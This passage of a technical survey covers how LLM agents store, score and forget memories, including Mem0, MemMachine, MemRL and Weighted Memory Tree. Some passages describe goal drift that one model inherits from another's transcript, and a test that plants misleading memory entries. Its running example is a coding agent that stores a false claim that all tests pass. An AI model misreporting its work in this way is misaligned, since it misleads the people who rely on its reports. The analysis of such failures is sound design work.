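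With the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4, HyMem correctly answered 66.7% of the questions on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The best rival method scored 60.6%, and ReAct, which keeps everything in one growing prompt, scored 56.6%. On Browsecomp-plus, a set of research questions with a fixed collection of documents, HyMem scored 61.3% and ReAct 56.6%. Most of the gain came from the 50 hardest questions, where the score rose from 14% to 30%. On the easiest 50, it fell from 94% to 90%.

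The weaker Qwen3-32B rose from 11.8% to 33.0% on GAIA but fell on Browsecomp-plus, from 32.0% with ReAct to 25.3% with HyMem. HyMem depends on the model writing clear assignments and reliable reports, so a weaker model may lose more at each handover than it gains from a cleaner prompt.

Wang and colleagues call the problem "context dilution", meaning that planning information makes up a shrinking share of the prompt. HyMem removes text, which fits the name, but it also rewrites the goals and next steps, so the scores don't show which change helped. Removing the memory notes lowered the Browsecomp-plus score by 9 points, and removing the separate reasoning sessions lowered it by 5.

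Neither benchmark tests whether an agent obeys a standing rule, and this design can fail to pass one to the executor. The executor receives its assignment and some notes on using tools, but not the planner's other notes. In a coding agent built this way, the executor, which writes to databases, won't receive the production ban unless the planner copies it into the assignment.

### Is this only poor instruction-following?

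How a model ranks conflicting instructions is a poor guide to whether it drifts. Menon and colleagues gave each model a profit goal in the system prompt and then a user message that asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had readily inherited drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, yet the thinking version had resisted drift better than Qwen. Ranking conflicting instructions is only one part of following instructions, so a broader weakness at following them could still explain the drift, with the history playing little part.

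An experiment could separate the explanations by putting the same decision after three different prompts:

| Prompt before the decision | What it means if the agent first breaks the rule here |
|---|---|
| The rule and the task only | Poor instruction-following |
| The rule, neutral text and the task | Dilution |
| The rule, a real history of the same length and the task | The content of the history outweighs the rule |

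In each case, the tester would use a separate copy of the session to ask the agent to state the rule, and would do another run without the rule to measure its influence. The tester should also vary how serious the consequences of breaking the rule are, because an agent that breaks minor and serious rules equally often isn't weighing their importance.

Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment comes close to this design. Models that kept to the goal in their own 30-step runs departed from it when they continued GPT-4o-mini's runs, so a general inability to follow the instruction can't explain the drift. However, they inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks along with the transcript, which gave them the extra task of selling those stocks. Giving the models the same portfolio without the transcript would show how much of the drift comes from the history.

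## What persistent memory systems keep and what they discard

Most persistent memory systems don't store everything that happens, and designers usually choose what to keep by how relevant, recent or important it looks. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proposes instead that a memory may lose the difference between two pasts if the agent can act about equally well without it. This is less demanding than keeping a belief state, which preserves every difference in what the agent should believe.

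### When two pasts can share a memory

In the paper's model, the agent sees the current query $q$ but can use its history $h$ only through one of $K$ memory states. Each action $a$ has an average value $\mu_q(h,a)$ between 0 and 1. Choosing it instead of the best action costs

$$\Delta_q(h,a) = \max_{a'} \mu_q(h,a') - \mu_q(h,a)$$

Two histories $h$ and $h'$ can share a memory state, with a loss of at most $\epsilon$, exactly when

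$$\min_{a}\ \max\{\Delta_q(h,a),\ \Delta_q(h',a)\} \le \epsilon$$

In words, a single action has to be nearly the best one for both. The paper's name for this condition is the forgetting boundary.

Suppose an assistant's history shows one of three things about a user: a peanut allergy, a dislike of peanuts, or a childhood peanut allergy that later tests no longer detected. The assistant may have to order lunch or brief a paramedic. The table uses invented numbers to show the loss from each action.

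| History | Lunch: peanut satay | Lunch: peanut-free curry | Paramedic: "peanut allergy" | Paramedic: "no current allergy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current allergy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Dislike | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Allergy since cleared | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 |

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, all three histories can share one state when the assistant orders lunch, because choosing the curry never loses more than 0.05. The paramedic query needs two states. The current allergy needs its own, because any answer it shares with another history loses at least 0.4. The dislike and the cleared allergy can share the other, because the right answer for both is "no current allergy". The number of states a query needs therefore depends on how many different actions the histories require, regardless of their length.

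Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two records can be merged. Software that relies on it might combine "allergic to peanuts" with "allergic to peanuts until tests cleared it", even though only the first describes a current allergy.

The boundary applies to one query at a time. In the model, the software chooses the memory state after seeing the query, while it still has the full history. The theorem therefore covers what the agent can do without when answering that query, not what the software can safely delete from disk. Deletion would be safe only if the histories passed the same test for every later query, and nobody knows those queries in advance. The coding agent doesn't need to remember the ban on writing to the production database while it restyles a button, but it does when it has to move a customer table.

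Testing histories in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose a menu has a peanut dish, a prawn dish and a cheese dish, and three possible users are allergic to peanuts, shellfish and milk respectively. Any two of them share one safe dish, but no dish is safe for all three. Even when the value of every action is known, deciding whether $K$ groups can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty may matter little in practice, though. On small artificial problems, a fast approximate method matched the best grouping when it had eight or more states, and its loss was about 9% higher with only three.

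The lack of feedback looks like a bigger obstacle. DeMem, which the researchers built on this theory, keeps up to ten slots of summary text and splits a slot when feedback shows that two cases in it need conflicting answers. On conversations, 85% of its splits were correct, but it missed 37% of the real conflicts. The theoretical version has to try every action repeatedly in each situation to be sure of a conflict, and no team would let an agent learn the production ban that way. The version for conversations instead looks for conflicting answers, with a language model judging whether each answer is right. Such feedback can't show that the ban matters until a task touches the production database.

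### How well similarity finds the evidence

The researchers tested their argument against description on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. For 1,000 pairs of questions, they measured how similar the relevant parts of the conversation were, then put the evidence for both questions into one memory of limited size and checked whether a model could still answer both. Similarity predicted success only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.103, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

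They also measured how much of the necessary evidence reached the model when every method was limited to the same amount of text. Similarity search recovered 66% of it, DeMem 83% and an ideal selection 89%. The gap was widest for questions about time, at 54% against 81%. Of the 127 questions that DeMem answered correctly and similarity search did not, similarity search had missed the evidence in 74 and buried it under other text in 34.

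The correlation is based on comparing two stretches of conversation with each other, whereas a search compares a question with a passage. Success also depended on whether both sets of evidence fitted into the available space. For these reasons, the correlation doesn't show that similarity search barely works. The recall figures are more informative, although DeMem had a judge's feedback while it built its memory and the search had none.

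### Keeping every message

The simplest way to avoid a bad decision about what to store is to store everything. *MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company MemVerge that does this. It saves each message as it arrives, with its author, time and session, without using a model to select which messages to keep. It then splits the message into sentences and indexes each one by meaning. When a search matches a sentence, the system retrieves the whole message along with the one before it and the two after it, since a reply such as "yes, do that" means little on its own.

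Nothing is lost at the write step, so what the agent recalls depends on the search. Du points out in his survey that the size of the indexed unit matters. Indexing single sentences or tool calls gives precise matches but can break up a chain of reasoning, while indexing whole sessions returns the relevant line with irrelevant text around it. Wang and colleagues' search also favoured the assistant's messages, which were longer and so contained more sentences that could match. In the coding agent's log, that bias would tend to rank the agent's remarks about the tests above the user's one-line ban.

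The log also doesn't show which statements are still valid. Its timestamps show that one server address is older than the other, but the model has to infer from them that the newer address replaced the older one. The false note that all tests pass looks like any other message.

### Extracting facts

Mem0 and several of its competitors store short facts that a language model extracts from the conversation. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original write step, which runs on each new pair of messages, usually a user message and the assistant's reply. The model reads the pair along with a summary of the conversation and the ten preceding messages, then lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the software finds the ten most similar records in the store. The model then chooses whether to add the fact as a new record, update an existing record, delete a record that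 the fact contradicts, or do nothing.

This design can lose information at two points. First, the store receives only what the model lists, which often leaves out the original wording and the reasons behind a decision. Later, an update or deletion can remove something the model listed. Suppose the user tells the coding agent, "For tonight's migration, you can write to production." If the model takes this as contradicting the ban, it may delete the ban permanently, even though the user lifted it for only one night.

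Mem0 removed updates and deletions from its write step in April 2026. According to its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and deletions sometimes removed information that would have been relevant later. The new write step uses a single model call that can only add records. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both cities.

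Mem0 tells customers in its migration guide, *Platform*, to expect the number of records to grow, and it relies on ranking at retrieval to put current facts first. Records that nobody has used for a while rank lower, but Mem0 never deletes or hides them for that reason. Because it keeps both the old and new versions of a fact, the model has to resolve the conflict when it reads them. In Mem0's own tests on histories of a million tokens, resolving contradictions was the weakest of ten categories.

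The redesign also changed how Mem0 treats the agent's own statements. The old version often ignored them, while the new one stores them with the same weight as the user's. This helps an agent remember things it should remember, such as having booked a flight. But the steps Mem0 describes don't include checking whether a statement is true, so an agent's claim that "all tests pass" could be stored even if it's false.

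*Cognis* (Daftari, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system from the company Lyzr that updates facts and keeps their history. It stores the raw messages in one index and the extracted facts in another. When a new fact supersedes an old one, the new record links to the one it replaces, and a flag shows which is current. A coding agent with such a store could use the new server address and still find out which server it tested on a month ago. Cognis also files each fact either under the user, for all sessions, or under a single session. If the production ban were filed under a single session, it would presumably not reach the next one.

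### Tiers that the model manages

MemGPT, now called Letta, leaves more of the decisions about what to keep and discard to the agent's own model. Du describes a small main memory in the prompt, backed by a searchable database of past events and a larger archive. This design is usually compared to a computer, which keeps current work in fast memory and everything else on disk. The model manages the tiers through tool calls such as core_memory_append, which adds text to the memory in the prompt, and archival_memory_search, which searches the archive.

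Text that leaves the prompt still exists, but it can affect a decision only if the model searches for it. The production ban is therefore best kept in the main memory, which is in the prompt at every step. The model has to identify the ban as important in the first session, when it is one instruction among many, and leave it in place when making room for other text. Du notes that the results depend on how well the model follows instructions and the system prompt explains the memory functions.

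Du's survey describes two other ways to assign control. Developers can write fixed rules, for example to delete records after a certain number of days. Such rules are predictable and easy to debug, but one based on age would delete the ban first, as a sliding window does. Alternatively, a model can learn when to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard. Agentic Memory does this with reinforcement learning, and the trained model learned, for instance, to summarise before the prompt is full.

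Learned control comes closest to the forgetting boundary because training rewards what the agent achieves with its memory. But a rule that rarely comes up would have little influence on training unless developers included tasks that test it.

### Linked notes and graphs

A list of separate facts doesn't show how they relate. A-MEM addresses this by having the model write each memory as a note with keywords, tags and links to related notes. The model may also revise its descriptions of older notes when it adds a new one. This keeps the collection coherent, but a mistaken new note can lead the model to change descriptions that were correct.

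Zep stores facts in a graph and tracks how they change over time. Wang and colleagues credit it with strong temporal reasoning but consider it complex to set up. Chhikara and colleagues describe both a basic and a graph version of the original Mem0 in one paper. The graph version works similarly to Zep. A model first picks out entities such as people, places and events, then connects them in triplets like (Alice, lives in, San Francisco). The software reuses an existing entity if it is similar enough to the new one. When a new relation appears to conflict with an old one, a model determines whether the old one is obsolete. If it is, the software marks it as invalid but doesn't delete it.

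This works well for the test server, because the old address stays in the graph for questions about earlier sessions but is labeled as no longer valid. The other two items fit less well, because a triplet has little room for conditions or doubt. The triplet (agent, must not write to, production database) captures the ban but would have to omit an exception for approved migrations. The false note might become (test suite, has status, passing), which omits the command that would show that only part of the suite ran.

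Some vendors' memory systems don't need a separate graph database. Mem0 no longer requires one and now uses the links between records only to improve their ranking. Daftari and colleagues left a graph database out of Cognis because combining keyword search with search by meaning gave them good results with a simpler system.

### Lessons and procedures

Other systems store what the agent learned from an event instead of the event. In Reflexion, the agent writes a critique of its attempt at a task and reads it before trying again. ReasoningBank draws reusable strategies from both successes and failures. Agentic Context Engineering collects such lessons as short entries in a "playbook". It edits the entries individually because a model that rewrites a whole text at once can lose detail, a problem called context collapse. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores each skill as runnable code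 with a description of what it does.

A lesson is short and can apply to new situations. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the system concludes that the user prefers dates with the day before the month. The new record leaves out how many corrections it rests on and whether they all concerned the same document. Someone would need the original messages to find out whether the user wanted that format only for one British client. Du describes this kind of generalisation as fragile and hard to validate.

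Reflection could help with the false note. If a release fails because nobody ran the full test suite, the agent might record that it should always run the full suite before declaring a release ready. This rule would prevent the same mistake in later releases, which correcting the one note would not. Voyager avoids the problem earlier by storing a routine only after verifying it. A coding agent could likewise save claims about tests only with the output of a complete run.

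These methods are poorly suited to preserving the user's ban on writing to the production database. An agent that has never broken the ban has no failure to reflect on, and successful sessions give it no reason to mention the ban. The instruction would have to enter the memory some other way.

### Files that the agent edits

Several agent products of 2026 keep their memory in ordinary text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. OpenClaw has MEMORY.md, in which Summer Yue's agent recorded her rule. The agent can edit these files with the tools it uses for any other file, when the user asks or when it judges that something is worth keeping.

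The file's main advantage is that people can read it. A user can check whether the production ban is there, word it precisely and delete a false line, which is much harder in a database of vectors. The software also loads the whole file instead of searching it, so the ban reaches the model even when the task doesn't mention databases. The software must still reload the file after each compaction, as Chen's results showed.

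An edit replaces the previous text, so the old server address is lost unless the team keeps earlier versions of the file. As the file grows, it takes more tokens to load and the risk of dilution rises. Mastra, which Wang and colleagues compare with their own system, automates something similar. Two background agents compress the conversation into a dated log that stays in the prompt. This makes retrieval unnecessary, but the agent can no longer search a broader collection of original material.

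### What remains of the three items

The table shows what the write step in four of these designs should produce for each of the coding agent's three items. These are expected outputs, not test results.

| Design | Ban on production writes | Test server's move | False note about the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim log (MemMachine) | The user's exact words | Both addresses, with dates | The agent's claim, with the messages around it |
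| Facts with updates and deletions (Mem0, 2025) | A paraphrase, if the model extracts it | Only the new address | Probably nothing, because the system often ignored the agent's statements |
| Facts that are only added (Mem0, since April 2026) | A paraphrase, if the model extracts it | Both addresses, as separate records | A fact with the same weight as the user's statements |
| File that the agent edits | The line that the agent or the user wrote | The new address, if the agent updated the line | "All tests pass", until someone changes it |

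The original Mem0 does well on the false note only because it often didn't store what the agent said. It would probably also have left out a correct report that the agent had moved the backups. The log and the current Mem0 keep more, but the model must later work out which address is up to date and whether the tests really passed.

### Original records and abstractions

Wang and colleagues argue for keeping the original messages. Extraction needs frequent model calls, any of which can introduce an error, and errors accumulate as the system updates its records. With the originals, an agent or an auditor can check what someone actually said. Keeping the originals can also reduce token use. On LoCoMo, MemMachine used 78% fewer input tokens than Mem0, though the comparison predates Mem0's redesign.

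In one reported comparison on LongMemEval, a benchmark for long conversations, better retrieval helped more than better storage. Retrieving 30 messages instead of 20 raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while indexing by sentence added only 0.8. But all the versions compared kept every message, so the result doesn't show that what a system stores matters little.

An experiment in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* suggests that what a memory system stores affects its performance. The researchers gave an ordinary retrieval system DeMem's method of selecting evidence but left its stored content unchanged. Its score on LoCoMo rose from 64% to 73%, still far below DeMem's 91%. They attribute the remaining gap to what DeMem stores, though other differences between the two systems may explain some of it.

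Original records also don't generalise. Mem0 gives the example of a user who orders pad thai every Friday for two months. An agent with eight separate orders in its store can look up what the user ate on 8 March, but those records don't help it much to recommend a restaurant for dinner. Someone or something must first infer that the user likes Thai food. Mem0's redesign didn't yet do this when the company announced it, but the company planned to work on matching patterns of behaviour next.

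Many systems keep both the original messages and the information extracted from them. MemMachine extracts a user profile from its stored messages and updates it as facts change, and Cognis stores messages alongside its extracted facts. The forgetting boundary supports keeping both, because a designer who doesn't know the later queries can't be sure that any extraction keeps enough. If the originals are still there, the software can extract from them again when a new kind of task comes up.

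Linking each fact to its source also makes the fact easier to check. The coding agent could trace the record "all tests pass" back to a command that ran only part of the suite, if the log includes commands as well as messages.

Storing original messages alongside the facts, summaries and lessons a model derives from them makes deletion harder. Du lists support for deletion requests as a requirement for a memory system. To remove a piece of information for a user, the software has to find the original message and everything derived from it.

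## How memory systems decide what counts most

A persistent memory may hold thousands of records, but only a few enter the prompt at each step, usually those with the highest scores. The memory can therefore make an important item prominent again only if its scores track importance. Most scores are based on things that are easier to measure, such as a record's age, its wording and how often the agent has used it.

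### Adding up recency, importance and relevance

The best-known scoring formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated town of 25 characters run by a language model. Each character has a list of everything it has observed, and the software scores every record against the current situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1\,\text{recency} + \alpha_2\,\text{importance} + \alpha_3\,\text{relevance}$$

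Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the character last retrieved the record, so it halves about every six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives the record when it is created. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales all three to between 0 and 1, weights them equally, and fills the prompt starting with the highest-ranked records.

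Suppose the coding agent's ban on production writes is 40 days old and no task has retrieved it. Its recency is $0.995^{960}$, or 0.008. With an importance of 1.0 and a relevance of 0.5, it scores 1.51. A chat from yesterday has a recency of 0.89, an importance of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.6, so it scores 1.69. The chat outranks the ban although it matters far less. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

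| Setting | Ban | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All weights 1, decay 0.995 an hour | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| Recency weight 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Importance weight 2 | 2.51 | 1.89 |
| Relevance weight 2 | 2.01 | 2.29 |
| Decay 0.9995 an hour | 2.12 | 1.79 |
| No decay for rules | 2.50 | 1.69 |

Either a recency weight below 0.80 or an importance weight above 1.22 puts the ban first. But these changes only guarantee that the ban outranks this particular chat. An error message from the last hour, with an importance of 0.7 and a relevance of 0.9, outranks the ban under every setting in the table. If the prompt has room for ten records, the ban stays in with one such message, but ten push it out. Only pinning, which puts the ban in every prompt without scoring it, keeps it there regardless of how other records score.

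The example also assumes that the model rated the ban correctly. *Generative Agents* has the model rate how "poignant" a memory is, on a scale from brushing one's teeth to a break-up or a college acceptance. Asking someone out on a date gets an 8. That scale suits characters in a simulated town, but a rule about databases isn't poignant and could get a low rating. If the ban's importance were 0.4, the ban would score 0.91, and neither halving the recency weight nor doubling the importance weight would put it ahead of the chat. The rating also never changes, so a record that turns out to matter later keeps its first rating. Importance ratings by a language model are still used, for example in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026). A coding agent would need a different question, such as how much harm ignoring the record would cause.

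### Forgetting curves and activation

*MemoryBank* (2023), a memory for AI companions, takes its decay from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human forgetting:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

Here $R$ is the share of information that remains after time $t$, and $S$ is the strength of the memory. Recalling an item makes it last longer. The decay of 0.995 an hour is the same curve with $S$ fixed at about 200 hours. *MemoryBank* justifies forgetting because it makes a companion seem more natural. That is a reasonable aim for a companion, but it is no reason to think that old, rarely recalled records are safe to lose.

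ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human cognition, combines how recently and how often a record was used. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) gives the activation $A_i$ of record $i$ as

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{j,i}, \qquad B_i = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}$$

The base level $B_i$ adds up the record's $n$ past uses. Each use counts for less as $t_k$, the time since that use, increases. The parameter $d$, usually 0.5, sets how quickly a use loses weight. The other term adds activation from the current context, where $W_j$ is the weight of element $j$ and $S_{j,i}$ is the strength of its link to the record.

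With time in days, a ban used once, 40 days ago, has an ACT-R base level of −1.84, while a record used on each of the last ten days has one of 1.61. ACT-R still discounts old records less than exponential decay does. Between day 1 and day 40, the contribution of a single use falls to 16% of its day-1 value, while recency in *Generative Agents* falls to 0.9%.

All three methods favour records that the agent has already retrieved. In *Generative Agents*, each retrieval resets a record's recency score to 1. If a chat like the one in the example arrives every day, the ban outranks the newest chat for 14 days after the ban was last retrieved. A ban retrieved every week therefore stays ahead, but one that goes unused for two weeks falls behind and becomes less and less likely to be retrieved again.

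ACT-R has two features that could limit this effect. According to *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a record counts as used when it matches a rule that the system carries out, whereas agent memories often count every retrieval, even if the model ignored the record. Uses close together also add less than uses spread over time. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) also weights each use so that the base level returns to a set target a short time later. These corrections stop popular records from rising without limit, but they don't raise a ban that the system has never retrieved.

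### Values learned from results

A developer can let the system learn from whether tasks succeed instead of choosing a formula. *Memory-R1* (2025) trains a model to choose among the same four operations as the original Mem0 (add, update, delete or do nothing). The reward depends on how well a second model answers later questions using the memory store, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains. This teaches the first model which operations to choose but doesn't give each record a value.

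Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, attach a value $Q$ to every stored experience. After each task, the software moves the value of every record it retrieved towards the reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

For the next task, it first selects records whose original task was similar enough to the new one, then ranks them by

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{similarity} + \lambda\,Q$$

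with both parts put on a common scale. The language model itself doesn't change. After ten passes through five sets of tasks, MemRL's average success rate was 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for the best rival and 67.9% for ordinary similarity search. Tasks that used records with the lowest values succeeded 21.5% of the time, and those with the highest, 88.1%.

That correlation doesn't show that the high-value records caused the successes. A record can gain value because it tends to appear in easy tasks or alongside better records. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call this the memory-reward trap. Let $v^1$ be the average reward when the software deliberately includes a record, and $v^0$ the average when it leaves the record out and keeps everything else the same. The record's real contribution is $\theta = v^1 - v^0$, much like the with-and-without measure of influence in the section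 on salience. But the software sees only $\mu$, the average reward on the occasions when it happened to retrieve the record. The record is in the trap when

$$\theta \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu > v^0$$

Suppose the coding agent's false note that all tests pass starts with a value of 0.5, and the software retrieves it in four tasks that succeed for other reasons. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its value rises to 0.80. More data doesn't fix this, because it makes the estimate of $\mu$ more precise without bringing $\mu$ closer to $\theta$. When Yang and colleagues made the software try neglected records more often, more records received feedback, but performance fell.

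Their own system keeps only four experiences per task, two from successes and two from failures, and replaces them as new ones arrive. It averaged 75.3% across three benchmarks, 2.9 points above the strongest rival tested on all three, with a store 84% smaller. The cap limits how many records can become overvalued at once, but it doesn't measure what any record contributes.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also gives credit to the memories that a useful memory came from. Suppose the ban was in the prompt when the agent worked out a safe procedure for migrations. If the agent later succeeds by following that procedure, MemRL rewards only the procedure. MemQ records which memories were in the prompt when each new one was created, and passes credit back along these links. The credit shrinks by a constant factor at each link, so with a factor of 0.5, a record two links back gets a quarter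 of it. This raised success on unseen tasks by an average of 2.5 points over the best baseline on five benchmarks. New records also start with the average value of the memories they came from, so a lesson drawn from an overvalued false note would start out overvalued too.

Learning from results suits procedures the agent uses often, but it gives a very weak signal for a prohibition that rarely affects the outcome. If a ban decides the outcome in one of every 200 tasks that retrieve it, it changes the average reward by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. By a formula that Yang and colleagues use, 212,000 retrievals per record would be enough to estimate the average reward that precisely for every record in a store of 1,000, with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but no coding team will come close to that number. The reward also has to reflect the damage,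 because an agent that writes to production despite a ban may well finish its task and receive the full reward.

### Testing the factors separately

*Learning What to Remember* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) tested several factors one at a time on 479 cases from LongMemEval. Each case has about 500 turns of conversation and a question that some of the turns help to answer. A program scored every turn and kept the top 30%. The table shows how much of the evidence for the answer the program kept when it couldn't see the question.

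| What the score used | Evidence kept |
|---|---|
| Emotional intensity | 20.1% |
| Similarity to the session's topic | 28.6% |
| Random choice | 30.0% |
| Recency | 36.8% |
| Reliability (user's statements above the model's) | 49.7% |
| Closeness to what the user usually talks about | 51.8% |
| The four factors other than recency, equal weights | 65.7% |
| The same four, learned weights | 77.0% |

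Recency was only slightly better than chance, which counts against using it alone to decide what to delete. Combining factors helped considerably, but a small neural network did no better than a weighted sum. The learned weights were highest for reliability and emotional intensity, and zero for the session's topic.

When the program had the question, similarity alone kept 97.9% of the evidence. Similarity therefore works well for finding information once the question is known, but badly for deciding in advance what to keep.

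The weights may not transfer to a coding agent. The evidence in this benchmark is mostly what users said about themselves, which gives an advantage to a score that favours users' statements. Chen and Cheng also measured whether the evidence survived, not whether a model then answered correctly, and they left out usage history and importance ratings by a language model.

In *MemRL*, Zhang and colleagues tested learned value by varying a weight, $\lambda$, from 0, which ranks records by similarity alone, to 1, which ranks them by learned value alone. Performance peaked at 0.5. With similarity alone, the system kept retrieving records that looked right but didn't help. Too much weight on value made results erratic, and the records often didn't fit the task.

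### Weighted Memory Tree

*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) combines scores with rules for taking whole groups of records out of use. The system arranges an agent's work as a tree of tasks, subtasks and actions. A successful action scores 0.75 and a failed one 0.30. A record's score falls only when the record was available for a prompt and the selector, a language model that sees the scores, passed it over; time alone never lowers it. The loss grows with each consecutive miss. If the decay rate were 0.9, five misses in a row would take a record from 0.75 to 0.15. Selecting the record resets the count of misses but doesn't restore its earlier score.

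Each branch of the tree also has a priority:

$$U = 0.6\,u_{\max} + 0.3\,\bar{u} - 0.2\,F - 0.2\,O$$

Here $u_{\max}$ and $\bar{u}$ are the highest and average scores in the branch, $F$ is the share of failed actions, and $O$ is the share of obsolete records. If the branch scores below 0.10, the software marks it obsolete and keeps it out of later prompts without deleting it. If only the actions are counted, a new branch with nothing but failures scores 0.07 and is marked obsolete, while one with three failures and a success scores 0.42 and stays. The software also replaces finished branches with summaries and reopens them if the agent returns to the task.

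The table gives the percentage of GAIA questions answered correctly, first for questions without attached files and then for all questions. The system in the middle row has the tree, the selector and the summaries, but not the scores or the suppression based on them.

| Memory | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.5 / 20.0 | 24.4 / 26.1 | 9.4 / 9.1 |
| Tree, selection and summaries | 18.9 / 15.8 | 29.1 / 28.5 | 17.3 / 20.0 |
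| Complete system | 33.9 / 29.7 | 33.1 / 30.9 | 17.3 / 24.8 |

The complete system beat the full history every time and used about a third fewer prompt tokens. Scoring and suppression together clearly helped Qwen, with 19 more correct answers out of 127 on the first set. Gemma gained five correct answers, and Llama gained none.

Dao and colleagues ran each question only once per configuration, and one result suggests that chance played a large part. Llama with the complete system correctly answered 22 of the 127 questions that had no files, and 41 of all 165 questions in a separate run. Unless the two runs differed a lot, it must have correctly answered half of the 38 questions with files, nearly three times its success rate on the others.

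In a separate test with unreliable records, 409 of 1,118 memory entries were deliberately misleading. They corrupted 99.5% of the critical reasoning steps when the agent had the full history, 63.1% when it had a tree without scores, and 41.9% when it had the complete system. Most of the protection therefore came from the tree and its rules for retiring branches, and less came from the scores. The reported processing times are about 0.1 milliseconds or less, too short for a call to a language model, so the test probably simulated the agent's reasoning.

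The scores reflect whether an action ran successfully, not whether its result was true. In Dao and colleagues' example, a web page with a fabricated author earns the same 0.75 as the official paper because both pages loaded. The coding agent's partial test run would also earn 0.75. The ban would have the opposite problem, since it would be available at nearly every step but rarely useful. The system's category of global memories, which decay without the growing penalty, would suit the ban better, but the GAIA tests didn't use it.

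### When a new fact replaces an old one

Decay can't represent when the test server's old address became false. Suppose the agent last retrieved the old address two days ago and stored the new one yesterday. With a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, their recency scores are 0.79 and 0.89, so the old address still ranks first if its relevance score is just over 0.10 higher. The ban's recency score has fallen to 0.008, even though the ban is still valid. Faster decay would widen the gap between the two addresses sooner, but it would also lower the ban's score sooner.

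The address should be handled by supersession, in which a newer fact retires the older one, as in Cognis and Zep. The software first has to recognise that both records describe the same property of the same thing. Weighted Memory Tree can retire a branch this way regardless of its score. For instance, the false author claim can become obsolete as soon as the agent finds the official paper.

Deciding what counts as a replacement is the difficult part. *Memory-R2* (2026) instructs its memory manager to delete a fact only when a new one proves it false, "not merely outdated". An update may refine or correct a record, but it must not remove earlier facts. Under these rules, the manager could rewrite the address record to say that the server moved from the old address to the new one, which keeps the history and makes clear which address to use.

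In practice, memory systems seem to replace stored facts rarely. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports a test of a manager built to the Memory-R1 specification, which made 65,411 decisions over 1,400 sessions. Only 1.7% were updates and 1.2% deletions, while 89.3% left the store unchanged. *Fortunate Recall* interprets this as a sign that the manager recognised facts already in the store, but a manager that missed contradictions would produce similar figures.

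Similarity between two records isn't enough reason to replace one with the other, as the example of the one-night permission to write to production showed. If the store gives that permission an end date, it can apply it that night and return to the ban on production writes in the morning.

### Rules that the query never mentions

Relevance scores depend on the query, so a standing rule can score low when it has nothing in common with the query. In Feng and colleagues' test, for example, the request for a spring picnic doesn't mention hay fever. *ActMem* (2026) criticises similarity search for missing past events that bear logically on a request but use different words. In its own benchmark, though, plain similarity search found the right material most often and still produced poor answers, so some of those failures came from how the model used the material.

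Spreading activation is one way to retrieve such rules. A task activates the records that match it, and those records pass some activation to the records linked to them. A request to change the customer table could activate the production database and, through it, the ban. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) describes SYNAPSE, an agent memory that works this way, and reports better recall on questions that require several linked facts. A record with many links passes less activation to each linked record, which keeps a task from activating the whole store. But if hundreds of records mention the production database, the ban could receive very little activation.

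The software could also search again just before the agent acts, using the agent's next command as the query. A command that names the production database resembles the ban far more than the user's request does. The search may still miss the ban if the command runs a script that gets the database's name from a configuration file.

Pinning doesn't depend on the query. Weighted Memory Tree already pins the current task and the tasks above it, which stay in every prompt whatever their scores. A developer could pin a list of standing rules in the same way, but the list has to stay short, or its rules will compete for attention. The harm from breaking a rule is a better reason to pin it than how often it comes up, because choosing by frequency would exclude the ban. Du writes that a general-purpose memory controller would have to learn, among other things, to keep rare but safety-critical information,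 but no such controller exists yet. For now, a person has to choose the rules and remove them when they no longer apply.

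## Memory held in model weights or internal state

Searching, scoring and pinning all end with the software putting text into the prompt. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, argues that what current systems call memory is mostly "external storage plus re-injection at inference time", and not really memory. The notes lengthen the prompt, but the model keeps no lasting record of facts it must not lose. In his example, a user mentions a food allergy in the first session and plans meals in the fifth. The allergy may be stored, but it has no effect unless the software retrieves it.

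Perrier and Bennett (2025) similarly argue in *Position* that adding earlier text leaves the underlying model stateless, so an agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone selected and summarised that text. Natangelo argues that larger models and longer windows cannot fix this, because the fault lies in the architecture.

The description is accurate. Retrieved text still competes for attention, and a false record can still mislead the model. The coding agent's note that all tests pass might do more harm as one of ten records than in a full transcript, where the partial run's output could contradict it.

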